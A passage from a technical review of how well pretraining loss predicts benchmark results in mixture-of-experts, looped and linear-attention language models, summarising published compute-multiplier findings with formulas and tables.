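Nearly all the evidence for shared curves comes from small models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' largest runs used 10²¹ FLOP, and Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million parameters. Training OLMo-3-7B on 5.73 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token. At that scale, the comparison with the concept-predicting model supports a shared curve for benchmark averages but not for every benchmark.

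The range of architectures is also narrow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the dominant designs, but they did not test mixture-of-experts models or looped models, which reuse the same layers several times. Other researchers have reported departures from a common curve for both. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work in which gradually deepening a model during training changed the relationship between loss and accuracy.

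For ordinary architectures trained on the same data, loss and a broad average of tasks should therefore give similar effective compute, perhaps within a few tens of percent at small scale. Estimates from single benchmarks can differ by much more. The 12-point shift behind M's 16-fold gap on reasoning would be too large to explain by sampling error in a test of several hundred questions. An analyst who found such a gap should first check whether M and the reference recipe had the same training data.

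## Mixture-of-experts models: loss, knowledge and reasoning

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are a good test of whether architecture changes the link function between loss and task performance, because several teams have trained them alongside dense models on the same text and measured both. At equal loss, MoE models tend to answer more factual questions correctly than dense models. Researchers disagree about whether MoE models also reason less well, and the answer seems to depend partly on how much training data the models get per parameter.

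### How routing works

In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A dense model has one feed-forward network per layer, while an MoE layer has many, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The MoE layer receives each token as a vector x and usually processes it in four steps.

1. A small matrix, the router, turns x into one score sᵢ for each expert.
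2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
3. It converts the k scores into weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum covers only the chosen experts.
4. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

If four experts get scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do no computation for this token.

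The router learns its scores along with the rest of the model, and it may come to send most tokens to the same few experts. To discourage this, developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective. Calculations of effective compute should exclude this penalty from the loss because they concern only prediction errors.

Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but barely changes the computation per token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained 16-layer models with a width (vector length) of up to 2,048. At that width, each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 4,096, or about 25 million parameters. With two active experts per layer, each token uses 0.8 billion expert parameters across the 16 layers. The experts together hold 6.4 billion parameters with 16 per layer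 and 52 billion with 128. Only the router's computation grows in the larger model, which adds less than half a percent to the total per token.

The rule of six therefore has to use active parameters, and the two models have almost the same training compute, but the larger one needs about eight times as much memory for its experts. Researchers call the share of inactive experts the model's sparsity. It is 87.5% with 16 experts and 98.4% with 128.

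### Compute multipliers on text and on tasks

*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) was an early direct comparison of MoE multipliers on different measures. The Meta team trained six dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four MoE models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Every second layer of the MoE models had 512 experts, two of them active for each token. All ten models trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of books, news, Wikipedia articles and web pages.

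No two models had exactly the same score, so the team interpolated on a logarithmic scale to estimate how much compute each architecture needs to reach a performance level t:

c(t) = exp(ln c_lo + r × (ln c_hi − ln c_lo)), where r = (t − t_lo) / (t_hi − t_lo)

Here t_lo and t_hi are the nearest results on either side of t, and c_lo and c_hi are the training compute used to reach them. The speedup is c_dense(t) / c_MoE(t), which is the compute multiplier with the dense transformer as the reference recipe.

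For example, the dense model with 6.7 billion parameters used 17.1 ZFLOP (one ZFLOP is 10²¹ operations) and reached a perplexity of 9.82 on held-out text from the training collection. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss. Two MoE models reached perplexities of 12.58 with 0.43 ZFLOP and 9.58 with 1.30 ZFLOP. By the formula, an MoE model would need 1.19 ZFLOP to reach 9.82, so the multiplier is 17.1/1.19, or about 14.

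The table shows the same calculation applied to the team's published results for four dense models. The Pile is a collection of text from 22 sources. The last column uses average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Dense model | Training compute (ZFLOP) | Multiplier on text like the training data | Multiplier on the Pile | Multiplier on six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 3.6 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
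| 2.7 billion | 7.1 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 17.1 | 14 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 13 billion | 32.7 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Artetxe and colleagues summarise these gains as 8 to 16 times on text like the training data, 2 to 4 times on the Pile, and about 4 times on tasks at modest budgets. The task gains are much closer to the gains on the Pile than to those on text like the training data, so most of the disagreement between loss and task performance comes from the choice of held-out text. The 52-billion-parameter MoE model had slightly lower perplexity on text like the training data than the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model, but its task average was four points lower. When matched to dense models by perplexity on the Pile, the three smaller MoE models score only about a point lower on tasks.

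One possible reason is memorization. The training set had only 112 billion tokens, so the models saw each token between two and three times on average. If some held-out passages closely resembled training passages, a model with more capacity to memorize would predict them better without improving much elsewhere.

Even when models are compared only by loss, the multiplier for the same pair of architectures can vary widely with the evaluation text. Relative to the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model, it is 7.7 on Wikipedia, 4.1 on general web pages, 2.5 on code from GitHub, 1.6 on ArXiv papers and 0.83 on DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics questions. The largest MoE model had a slightly lower perplexity than the dense model on DM Mathematics, 7.63 against 7.66, but it had used 30% more compute.

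The multiplier also varies by task. Relative to the 2.7-billion-parameter dense model, it is about 6 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, and 4.4 on HellaSwag. It is only 1.7 on the reading test ReCoRD and 1.4 on WinoGrande, where a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Some of this spread is probably noise. Artetxe and colleagues could not say what makes a task favourable to MoE models.

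### Scale and fine-tuning

The multipliers for the Pile and for tasks fell by about half as dense compute rose ninefold. This seems to conflict with later estimates, cited by Forethought, that the gain from MoE models grows with compute. The fixed training length may explain part of the difference. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter for the smallest MoE model but only 0.27 for the largest. The smallest dense model got 2,400 tokens per parameter, far more than the usual recommendation of about 20, and probably would have done better as a larger model trained for less time. At small budgets, the dense models therefore perform worse than compute-optimal ones would, which inflates the multiplier.

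The gain also shrinks when the prompt contains worked examples. Averaged over three tasks, examples raised the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model's accuracy by 3.6 points, to 69.3%, but the largest MoE model's by only 2.3 points, to 70.1%. On these tasks, the multiplier relative to the dense model falls from 1.6 without examples to 1.0 with them.

Fine-tuning on a task's own training questions reversed the MoE model's advantage. The MoE model, with 207 billion parameters, scored 70.5% on HellaSwag before fine-tuning and 42.2% after it. The 1.3-billion-parameter dense model, which had used slightly less compute, rose from 58.4% to 74.1%. On five of the eight datasets, the fine-tuned MoE model scored below even the 125-million-parameter dense model, which had used a thirteenth of the compute. The MoE model's multiplier on those datasets would therefore be less than 0.08.

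Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model in the same way, and they suggest that updating only some parts of an MoE model might work better. The low figure may therefore reflect an unsuitable fine-tuning method more than a lasting weakness of MoE models. Still, a multiplier measured right after pretraining may not hold after later steps such as fine-tuning.

### Why experts might favour memorization

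Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixture of Parrots* that extra experts help a model store facts but cannot replace width in some kinds of reasoning. They prove a version of this claim for single-layer transformers.

Their reasoning problem gives the model a list of connections between points and asks whether a path of exactly two steps leads from a source to a destination. Let V be the number of points, N the length of the input, m the model's width and H its number of attention heads. The model can solve the problem only if

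m × H ≥ constant × V / log N

The number of experts does not appear in this bound. To answer, the model must compare the source's neighbours with the destination's, and attention must deliver that information to the feed-forward part. Attention can deliver only m × H numbers, each with about log N bits of precision. If that is too little to record the relevant neighbours, no expert can recover the missing information, because the experts act only after attention has finished. A dense model of width V can solve the problem.

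The proof shows a disadvantage for MoE models only when they have the same total number of parameters as dense models. Splitting a fixed number of parameters among K experts reduces the width by a factor of √K, so with enough experts the model becomes too narrow. At equal width, which is closer to a comparison at equal compute, the bound is the same for dense and MoE models, so extra experts neither help nor hurt on this problem. Deeper models may avoid the limit by solving the problem in stages.

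For memorization, Jelassi and colleagues consider n random sequences, each with an arbitrary yes-or-no label. There are 2ⁿ ways to label them, so any model that can learn every labelling needs roughly n parameters. A dense model uses all of these for every token. An MoE model can divide the sequences among K experts, and its number of active parameters is then roughly

n / K + K × m

The best choice of K is √(n/m), which makes the total number of active parameters about √(n × m). For a billion sequences (n) and a width of 1,000 (m), that is about a million active parameters instead of a billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The MoE model must still store about a billion parameters.

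Two experiments with small transformers showed the pattern the theory predicts. In the first, models memorized phone books of 100,000 to 3 million invented names and numbers. The largest book a model could recall with over 90% accuracy depended on the model's total parameter count, whether or not it had experts. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

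In the second, models learned to find the shortest path between two points in graphs with 50 points. Each model trained on a million graphs and then tried to solve 1,000 new ones. Widening a dense model consistently raised its accuracy, but adding experts helped little. Active parameters predicted performance better than total parameters did.

### Knowledge and reasoning at equal loss

Jelassi and colleagues then pretrained language models on about 65 billion tokens each. They trained one set on educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and another on mathematical text. The MoE models had between 8 and 64 experts per layer, except for one narrow model with 256, and used two experts per layer for each token. No model had more than 2.1 billion parameters.

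On five tests of world knowledge, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, MoE models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters, despite using far fewer parameters for each token. On nine commonsense tests and five mathematics tests, they did worse than dense models of equal total size. These comparisons are useful when memory is limited, but they are weak evidence about effective compute because the dense models used much more compute.

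At equal perplexity on held-out training text, the MoE models did better than dense models on world knowledge and about the same on commonsense and mathematics.

Dense and MoE models therefore appear to share a link function for reasoning but not for knowledge. With a dense reference recipe, the loss-matched multiplier of these MoE models would be about right for reasoning and too low for factual questions. Model M in the earlier examples has the opposite pattern. In these experiments, MoE models reasoned about as well as dense models with the same loss and did better on knowledge tasks, so the paper's subtitle, *Experts Improve Memorization More than Reasoning*, does not mean that MoE models reason worse than their loss would predict.

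Two features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. The natural-language training data included the benchmarks' own training questions, so the held-out text partly resembled the tests. That may be why Jelassi and colleagues found no deficit for MoE models on commonsense tests at equal loss, while the 2021 MoE models had scored about four points below dense models with similar loss on familiar text. The results are also averages over several benchmarks, which can hide differences between tasks.

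In mathematics, MoE models above 159 million parameters had a larger gap than dense models between their accuracy on problems they had seen in training and on new ones. Jelassi and colleagues interpret this as a greater tendency to memorize. Some of an MoE model's lower loss on mathematical text might then come from remembered solutions, which don't help with new problems.

### When lower loss comes with worse reasoning

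Nakamura and colleagues found a stronger effect in a larger set of MoE models. They trained each model on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical text. They varied the width from 512 to 2,048, the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256, and the number of active experts from 2 to 16. They measured both accuracy and answer loss on the benchmarks for each model.

With width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts steadily lowered pretraining loss and improved results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, which the team classes as memorization tasks. On GSM8K and a similar test, GSM-Plus, answer loss fell at first and then rose, even though pretraining loss was still falling. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell.

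Past the turning point, adding experts lowers pretraining loss and so raises loss-matched effective compute, but it reduces task-matched effective compute on GSM8K. The link function for these models is not monotone, so the shared-link condition fails even among MoE models that differ only in their number of experts.

The team repeated the experiment with models trained mostly on Python code and found the same pattern on HumanEval and MBPP. The effect on GSM8K remained when the pretraining data excluded GSM8K's training questions and synthetic problems based on them. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an oddity of one benchmark.

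Nakamura and colleagues relate the effect to two quantities, one of which is active compute. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those with more active experts did better on mathematics. Models with more active parameters also reached a lower answer loss before it began to rise. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so more active parameters meant more training compute. A sparser model can therefore reach the same pretraining loss with less compute, which gives it a higher loss-matched multiplier, but still do worse on mathematics.

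The other quantity is the number of training tokens per total parameter. Mathematics accuracy peaked at a ratio of about 20, while TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the ratio fell. With 125 billion tokens, a ratio of 20 corresponds to a model with about 6 billion parameters. The model of width 2,048 with 128 experts and two active has about 52 billion parameters, or 2.4 tokens per parameter. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert trains on about 2 billion tokens, compared with nearly 16 billion in a model with 16 experts. That may be enough to store facts but too few to learn a general method for solving problems.

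Twenty tokens per parameter is not a universal optimum. Because the number of tokens was fixed, the models with more than 20 tokens per parameter were also the smallest, and their lower scores may reflect their size. When the team trained one model with 16 experts on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 31.8% to 36.3%, even though it now had well over 100 tokens per parameter. Its TriviaQA accuracy rose much more, from 27.9% to 53.5%. The team attributes the difference to the extra data, which was mostly general web text with little mathematics.

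Further training on mathematics did not restore the lost ability. The team trained the models on GSM8K problems using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those better than the group's average. Scores rose overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer.

Extra computation at test time had a similar result. Taking each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at each problem raised accuracy, but the decline remained. With even more samples, the decline gradually shrank for models with eight active experts and grew for models with two. Activating more experts at test time than in training also brought no lasting gain.

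However, reinforcement learning changed the pattern somewhat after the team removed the GSM8K-related data from pretraining, and the team left the reason for future work. GRPO training also lasted only 105 steps, so the experiment doesn't rule out that longer training on more varied problems could repair the pattern.

### Why the two studies differ

Jelassi and colleagues found that MoE and dense models with the same loss reason about equally well, while Nakamura and colleagues found that sparser models can reason worse at the same loss. The two studies covered different ranges. The table uses parameter counts calculated from the model dimensions where the 2025 paper does not list them.

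| | Jelassi and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | about 65 billion | 125 billion |
| Largest total size | 2.1 billion parameters | at least 52 billion |
| Fewest tokens per total parameter | about 30 | 2.4 or fewer |
| Comparison | MoE models and dense models | MoE models of different sparsity |
| HellaSwag counted as | reasoning | memorization |
| Reasoning at equal loss | about the same | worse in sparser models |

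The amount of training data per parameter most likely explains why Jelassi and colleagues' 2024 study did not find a decline in reasoning. The decline appeared in models with fewer than about 20 tokens per parameter, and all of their models had more.

The two studies also define "reasoning" differently. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag, PIQA and science questions as reasoning, although a model can answer many of these from general knowledge. Performance on HellaSwag kept improving in the 2025 study too, so the results for that benchmark agree and only its label differs. However, both studies also tested models on GSM8K, so labels cannot explain the whole disagreement.

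Active compute makes the results harder to reconcile. A dense model uses more active parameters than an MoE model with the same loss. If active compute helped reasoning at every scale, the dense models in the 2024 study should have had an advantage in mathematics at equal loss, but the team found none. The effect may appear only in larger models. Nakamura and colleagues found that greater sparsity still improved mathematics performance when the number of active parameters was small, and that denser models did better only as that number grew.

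Sparsity may not be the root cause. In a separate experiment with 16 experts, Nakamura and colleagues changed only the learning rate and the scale of the initial parameters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those trained with lower learning rates or smaller initial parameters did better on mathematics but differed little in memorization. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the learning rate hardly changes the loss-to-loss curve, but the tests they averaged may be less sensitive to such choices than mathematics benchmarks are.

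### Sparsity scaling laws and larger models

Scaling laws for MoE models usually predict loss. In one common form, which Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, use as their starting point, loss depends on active parameters N, training tokens D and the number of experts:

L = A × Ê^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê) + B × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

Ê is a transformed count of experts that levels off at a fitted maximum, c is the loss floor, and the other constants come from fitting the law to training runs. Because the exponents on N and D change with the number of experts, the curves for dense and MoE models need not be parallel.

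A developer can use such a law to choose the sparsity with the lowest loss for a given budget. The resulting model will suit factual questions, but if data is scarce it may have too many experts for mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues say that their finding on memorization agrees with *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), in which sparser models did better on question answering at equal compute. They also cite a study by Roberts and colleagues in which knowledge questions benefited more from extra parameters and coding tasks more from extra data.

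The 2026 study by Chen and colleagues at Meta gives the clearest recent counter-evidence. They trained models with 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 billion active parameters on 100 to 500 billion tokens, with up to 16 times as many experts as each token used. At equal training compute, adding experts consistently improved both the average of 14 benchmarks and a reasoning score based on GSM8K and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. At 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, models with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least eight times as many experts as each token used beat a dense model with 1.0 billion parameters on both measures.

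Much of this result fits with Nakamura and colleagues' findings. At 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the rule of six gives a model with 0.3 billion active parameters about 280 billion training tokens. With an eightfold expansion, the model has 1.3 billion total parameters and gets more than 200 tokens for each. But a model with 1.0 billion active parameters and a sixteenfold expansion would have roughly 10 billion in total and get fewer than 10 tokens per parameter at the same compute budget. If extra experts improved reasoning even at that ratio, 20 tokens per parameter is not a general threshold. However, these models also have few active parameters compared with the largest in the 2025 study, and Nakamura and colleagues found that sparsity still helps mathematics at small active sizes.

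Chen and colleagues compared models at equal compute, not at equal loss, so their results show that reasoning improves as experts are added, but not whether it improves as much as the lower loss would predict. An MoE model can beat a dense model on GSM8K and still have a smaller compute multiplier on GSM8K than on pretraining loss.

Leading commercial and open models show that mixture-of-experts models can reason well, but not that their reasoning kept pace with improvements in loss. Nakamura and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as flagship models that use experts, and they credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, with the best mathematics results of its time. However, no developer has published a dense model with the same data, loss and later training for comparison, and reinforcement learning accounts for an unknown part of these models' scores.

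The claim that MoE models improve more in loss than in reasoning is therefore too broad. It is well supported for models with many experts and little data per parameter, at least up to tens of billions of total parameters. In the 2024 experiments, which used at least 30 tokens per parameter, reasoning performance matched the level predicted from loss. Nakamura and colleagues expect that larger training sets could favour sparser models even for reasoning, but their trillion-token run could not test this because it used a single level of sparsity.

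## Looped and recurrent designs: task gains that loss does not predict

Mixture-of-experts models add parameters with almost no extra computation per token. Looped transformers instead add computation without adding parameters, by running the same block of layers more than once. A model that runs 12 layers twice uses as much computation per token as a model with 24 separate layers, but stores only half as many. Applying the rule of six therefore requires counting looped parameters once for every pass.

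Each pass starts from the results of the previous one, so looping gives the model more sequential steps, which some problems need. For example, to find d when a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, a model must look up d and then b. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small transformers to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. On sums of 32 numbers, a model with one layer got 0% right when it ran the layer once and 99.6% when it ran the layer 12 times. A model with 12 separate layers got 100%.

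### Worse loss, better reasoning

The team then trained language models with up to about a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. In the table, closed-book questions test stored facts, while open-book questions come with a passage to read. The reasoning primitives are small puzzles like the one about d.

| Measure | 12 layers, run once | 12 layers, run twice | 24 separate layers | Multiplier from looping |
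|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative compute | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 | 0.6 |
| Closed-book questions | 8.2% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 0.6 |
| Open-book questions | 26.9% | 30.8% | 33.9% | 0.7 |
| Mathematics word problems | 26.7% | 34.3% | 29.3% | more than 3 |
| Reasoning primitives | 35.7% | 51.2% | 47.5% | 1.2 |

The last column roughly estimates the looped model's compute multiplier from these results, with unlooped models as the reference recipe. Let g be the share of the gap between the two unlooped models that the looped model covers. If results improve steadily with the logarithm of compute, the multiplier is 2^(g − 1). By loss, the looped model matched an unlooped model with less than two-thirds of its compute, but on the reasoning primitives it matched one with 20% more.

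The mathematics figure deserves little weight because the two unlooped models differ by only 2.6 points. The team also looped blocks of eight, six and four layers, always with 24 layer executions in total. The same calculation for those models gives multipliers of 0.7 to 1.1 on mathematics and 1.7 to 1.8 on the primitives, but only 0.4 to 0.5 on loss.

Saunshi and colleagues also compared models at equal loss by plotting scores against log perplexity during training. On closed-book questions, looped and unlooped models followed nearly the same line. On open-book questions and mathematics, looped models scored higher at the same loss, and the difference was larger on the primitives. This pattern is the reverse of the 2024 result for mixture-of-experts models, which shared a link function with dense models for reasoning but not for knowledge.

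A model may not need to loop to get this effect. The team trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive blocks of four layers towards the same weights. Its perplexity was 7.38, against 7.40 without the penalty, so its loss-matched multiplier was about 1. But its mathematics score rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and its score on the primitives rose from 47.5% to 57.2%. A weaker penalty lowered the primitives score to 42.5%, which suggests these scores are erratic.

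Later studies of dense models confirm the loss penalty more firmly than the reasoning gain. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted 116 training runs to

L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec the number that run r times, and D the number of training tokens. Another pass would add nothing if φ were 0 and as much as new layers if φ were 1. The team estimated φ at 0.46. At 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with four passes had a loss of 2.362, compared with 2.311 for an unlooped model. By the team's scaling law for unlooped models, the looped model had an effective-compute multiplier of about 0.6.

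Refitting the law to answer loss gave a φ of 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension, so looping did less harm on these tasks than on pretraining loss. Results for mathematics and reasoning were too noisy to fit. In a single larger comparison at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the looped model's pretraining loss was 0.061 nats higher, but its answer loss on reasoning primitives was 0.005 nats lower. Schwethelm and colleagues consider the link between φ and reasoning unresolved.

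The pattern also extends beyond the transformer. *CHASE* (2026) reports that looped versions of both LLaMA-2 and the state-space model Mamba-2 had worse perplexity than deeper unlooped models of equal compute, but the looped models' average task scores were competitive and sometimes better.

A looped model can also run at different depths after training. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 61% on GSM8K with one pass, 77% with two, 82% with three and 83% with four. An unlooped model of the same size scored 69%, and one with 3.9 billion parameters, which matched the inference compute of three passes, scored 83%. Looping gave no clear advantage on GSM8K at equal inference compute, although it needed far fewer parameters. Because the score varies with the number of passes, a looped model's task-matched effective compute depends on how many passes the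 tester allows.

### SMELT: matching compute, parameters and memory

At equal compute, a dense looped model has fewer parameters than an unlooped one, so its higher loss might come from the missing parameters and not from looping. In *SMELT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects with mixture-of-experts models, where extra experts can replace the missing parameters.

Their looped design, also called SMELT, runs the middle half of its layers twice. One baseline has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The matching looped model executes 18 layers, so the team reduced its width to 1,056 to save compute and raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to recover the lost parameters. They also adjusted its attention heads to keep the memory cache close to the baseline's size. The cache stores data about earlier tokens and limits how much text a deployed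 model can handle. The looped model uses 2.9% more compute per token than the baseline and has 0.4% more parameters and a 3.1% larger cache.

The team trained such pairs at four sizes and four levels of sparsity, up to 54 billion parameters excluding embeddings. They trained both models in a pair on the same tokens in the same order. They branched off six finished models from each training run, each with a different amount of training, which gave 96 matched pairs. The six pairs from one configuration share most of their training, so the 96 pairs amount to 16 independent comparisons.

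With the parameters matched, looping lowered the loss. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law to each design and calculated how much compute looping saves at equal loss. A saving converts to a compute multiplier by

multiplier = 1 / (1 − saving)

| Looped model's compute | Saving at 85%, 95% and 97% sparsity | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10.0%, 7.8%, 6.8% | 1.11, 1.08, 1.07 |
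| 10²¹ FLOP | 18.0%, 15.8%, 14.7% | 1.22, 1.19, 1.17 |
| 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 23.5%, 20.9%, 19.6% | 1.31, 1.26, 1.24 |

Between the first two rows, the multiplier grows by roughly 9% with each tenfold increase in compute. At 97% sparsity and 10²¹ FLOP, the 95% interval for the saving is 8% to 25%, which is a multiplier of 1.09 to 1.33. At 10²² FLOP, which is beyond the data, the interval for the multiplier widens to between 1 (no saving) and about 2.

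The gain also depends on the held-out text. At 10²¹ FLOP and 95% sparsity, looping saved 20.4% of the compute on code (a multiplier of 1.26), 16.6% on mathematics and science (1.20), and 14.8% on web text (1.17). For each kind of text, the team kept the exponents from the overall fit and refitted only the other constants. If looping changes the exponent for code more than for web text, these estimates would not reflect the difference.

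### The residual test

A model with lower loss should usually score higher on benchmarks, so a higher score alone does not show that looping changes the link function. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether looped models scored higher than their loss predicted. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the losses and scores of the 96 baseline models:

ŷ(L) = b + a / (1 + exp(α × (L − τ)))

This is the same four-constant curve that Xiao and colleagues used to relate loss to scores. For a looped model with loss L and score y, the residual is

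δ = y − ŷ(L)

A positive δ means the looped model lies above the baseline's link function. The table gives average residuals in percentage points. DCLM Core is the average score on 22 tasks, rescaled so that a near-chance reference baseline scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. Its five task categories include reading, world knowledge and symbolic problems.

| Active parameters of the baseline | DCLM Core | MMLU | Reading | World knowledge | Symbolic problems |
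|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 200 million | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 600 million | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| All | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

There is almost no excess on world knowledge, which agrees with Saunshi and colleagues' results on closed-book questions. As models grow, the excess shrinks on reading and rises on symbolic problems, which have the largest excess of any category in the biggest models.

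The excess is small compared with the variation between individual runs. In an earlier sweep at 95% sparsity that varied only how many of the 12 layers looped, DCLM Core was 29.7% with six looped layers and 31.8% with eight, although the model with eight had slightly higher loss. Averaging over 16 configurations removes much of this noise, but each model size has only four, so the growth with size is less certain than the overall excess. The excess in answer loss on nine tasks, a smoother measure, also grows with size, from 0.0017 nats in the smallest models to 0.0123 in the largest.

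The baseline curve could also create part of the trend. It pools baseline models of every size and sparsity, so large ones might lie slightly above it too. Subtracting each baseline model's residual from its looped partner's would remove this effect.

Some of the excess probably comes from the format of the tests. Looping raised average accuracy by 0.9 points with no worked examples in the prompt and by 1.9 points with one. It also lowered the loss about 1.5 times as much on documents longer than 256 tokens as on shorter ones. Fifteen of the 22 DCLM Core tasks include examples, so the benchmark may favour text on which looping helps most. In one attention head of the largest model, the second pass moved attention from the start of the text to the answers in the examples. Wang and colleagues regard this as a description of the model, not yet a causal explanation.

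As with M's tests, converting a residual in points to a compute multiplier depends on how quickly the reference recipe's score rises with compute. Two baseline models with 200 million active parameters allow a rough estimate. The one with more experts had a loss 0.071 nats lower and scored 4.4 points higher, or 62 points per nat. At that rate, the residual of 0.9 points corresponds to about 0.014 nats. Looping lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats at this size, so the residual makes the total gain about 70% larger. Increasing the logarithm of a loss-matched multiplier of 1.17 by the same 70% would give a multiplier of roughly 1.3 on DCLM Core.

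The shift behind M's high reasoning multiplier was 12 points, about ten times the average excess for SMELT. The 24-layer model with similar blocks had shifts of 7 to 10 points at equal loss on narrow sets of tasks.

### Fixed memory and recall

Other designs are recurrent along the text instead of through the layers. An ordinary transformer uses softmax attention, which keeps a record of every earlier token and can look back at any of them. State-space models such as Mamba, and a related family called linear attention, compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. In its simplest form, linear attention updates its state S at each token by

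S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

where the vector k_t acts as a label and v_t as the content stored under it. The cost per token stays the same however long the text becomes, but new entries increasingly interfere with old ones.

A fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy. A state of m bits can take at most 2^m values, but there are D^L possible strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that the chance of copying a random string perfectly is therefore below 2^m / D^L. A two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the text and repeating what came next.

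A recurrent model with a fixed state size cannot copy strings that are too long for its state to store, however much it is trained. If such a model is the reference recipe, a transformer's effective compute on copying those strings is infinite. This limit rarely matters in practice, since a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens. But recurrent models also learn copying more slowly. In experiments with strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many training examples as transformers did.

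In the same study, Mamba models had lower perplexity on the Pile than Pythia transformers of similar size, but the transformers were much better at copying and at finding a number in a phone book included in the prompt. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Mamba and Llama models with equal loss had similar average answer loss. That average included benchmarks such as HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, whose short questions require little recall from a long prompt.

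Average loss can hide a recall problem because few tokens depend on recall. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained four linear-attention models and a softmax transformer, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens. They measured loss separately on tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text. The linear models' loss on these tokens was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's, but because the tokens made up 1.7% of the total, this added only 0.002 to 0.004 nats to the average.

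The best linear model, Kimi Delta Attention, was worse than the transformer at recall but predicted all other tokens 0.02 nats better, so its average loss was lower. Its loss-matched multiplier would therefore be above 1.

The size of the recall gap depends on how the models are prompted. The team replaced the answers in TriviaQA's supporting documents and checked how often models gave the replacement. With the original question, the transformer did so 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%, a gap of 2 points. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%, a gap of 13.5 points. A benchmark of ordinary questions would have shown only the smaller gap.

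Many developers now build hybrid models, such as Jamba, Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and IBM's Granite 4.0, which use softmax attention in some layers and a recurrent mechanism in the rest. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the softmax layers perform the lookup, while the linear-attention layers help determine what to look up. Hybrids should therefore have a smaller recall gap than fully recurrent models, but a multiplier measured on average loss would be a poor test of this, for the same reason as before.

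Recurrent models can also learn to recall more than they usually do. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single linear-attention layer directly on recall, with a state the same size as those in their language models, and it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 stored pairs. They then changed the last 20% of language-model training by repeating sentences within a text and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context, while keeping the architecture and number of training tokens the same. This closed the gap in loss on distant rare pairs between the recurrent model and a transformer with standard training. General language modelling became slightly worse, so loss-matched effective compute fell even though recall improved.

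## Post-training and targeted data: benchmark gains that pretraining loss misses

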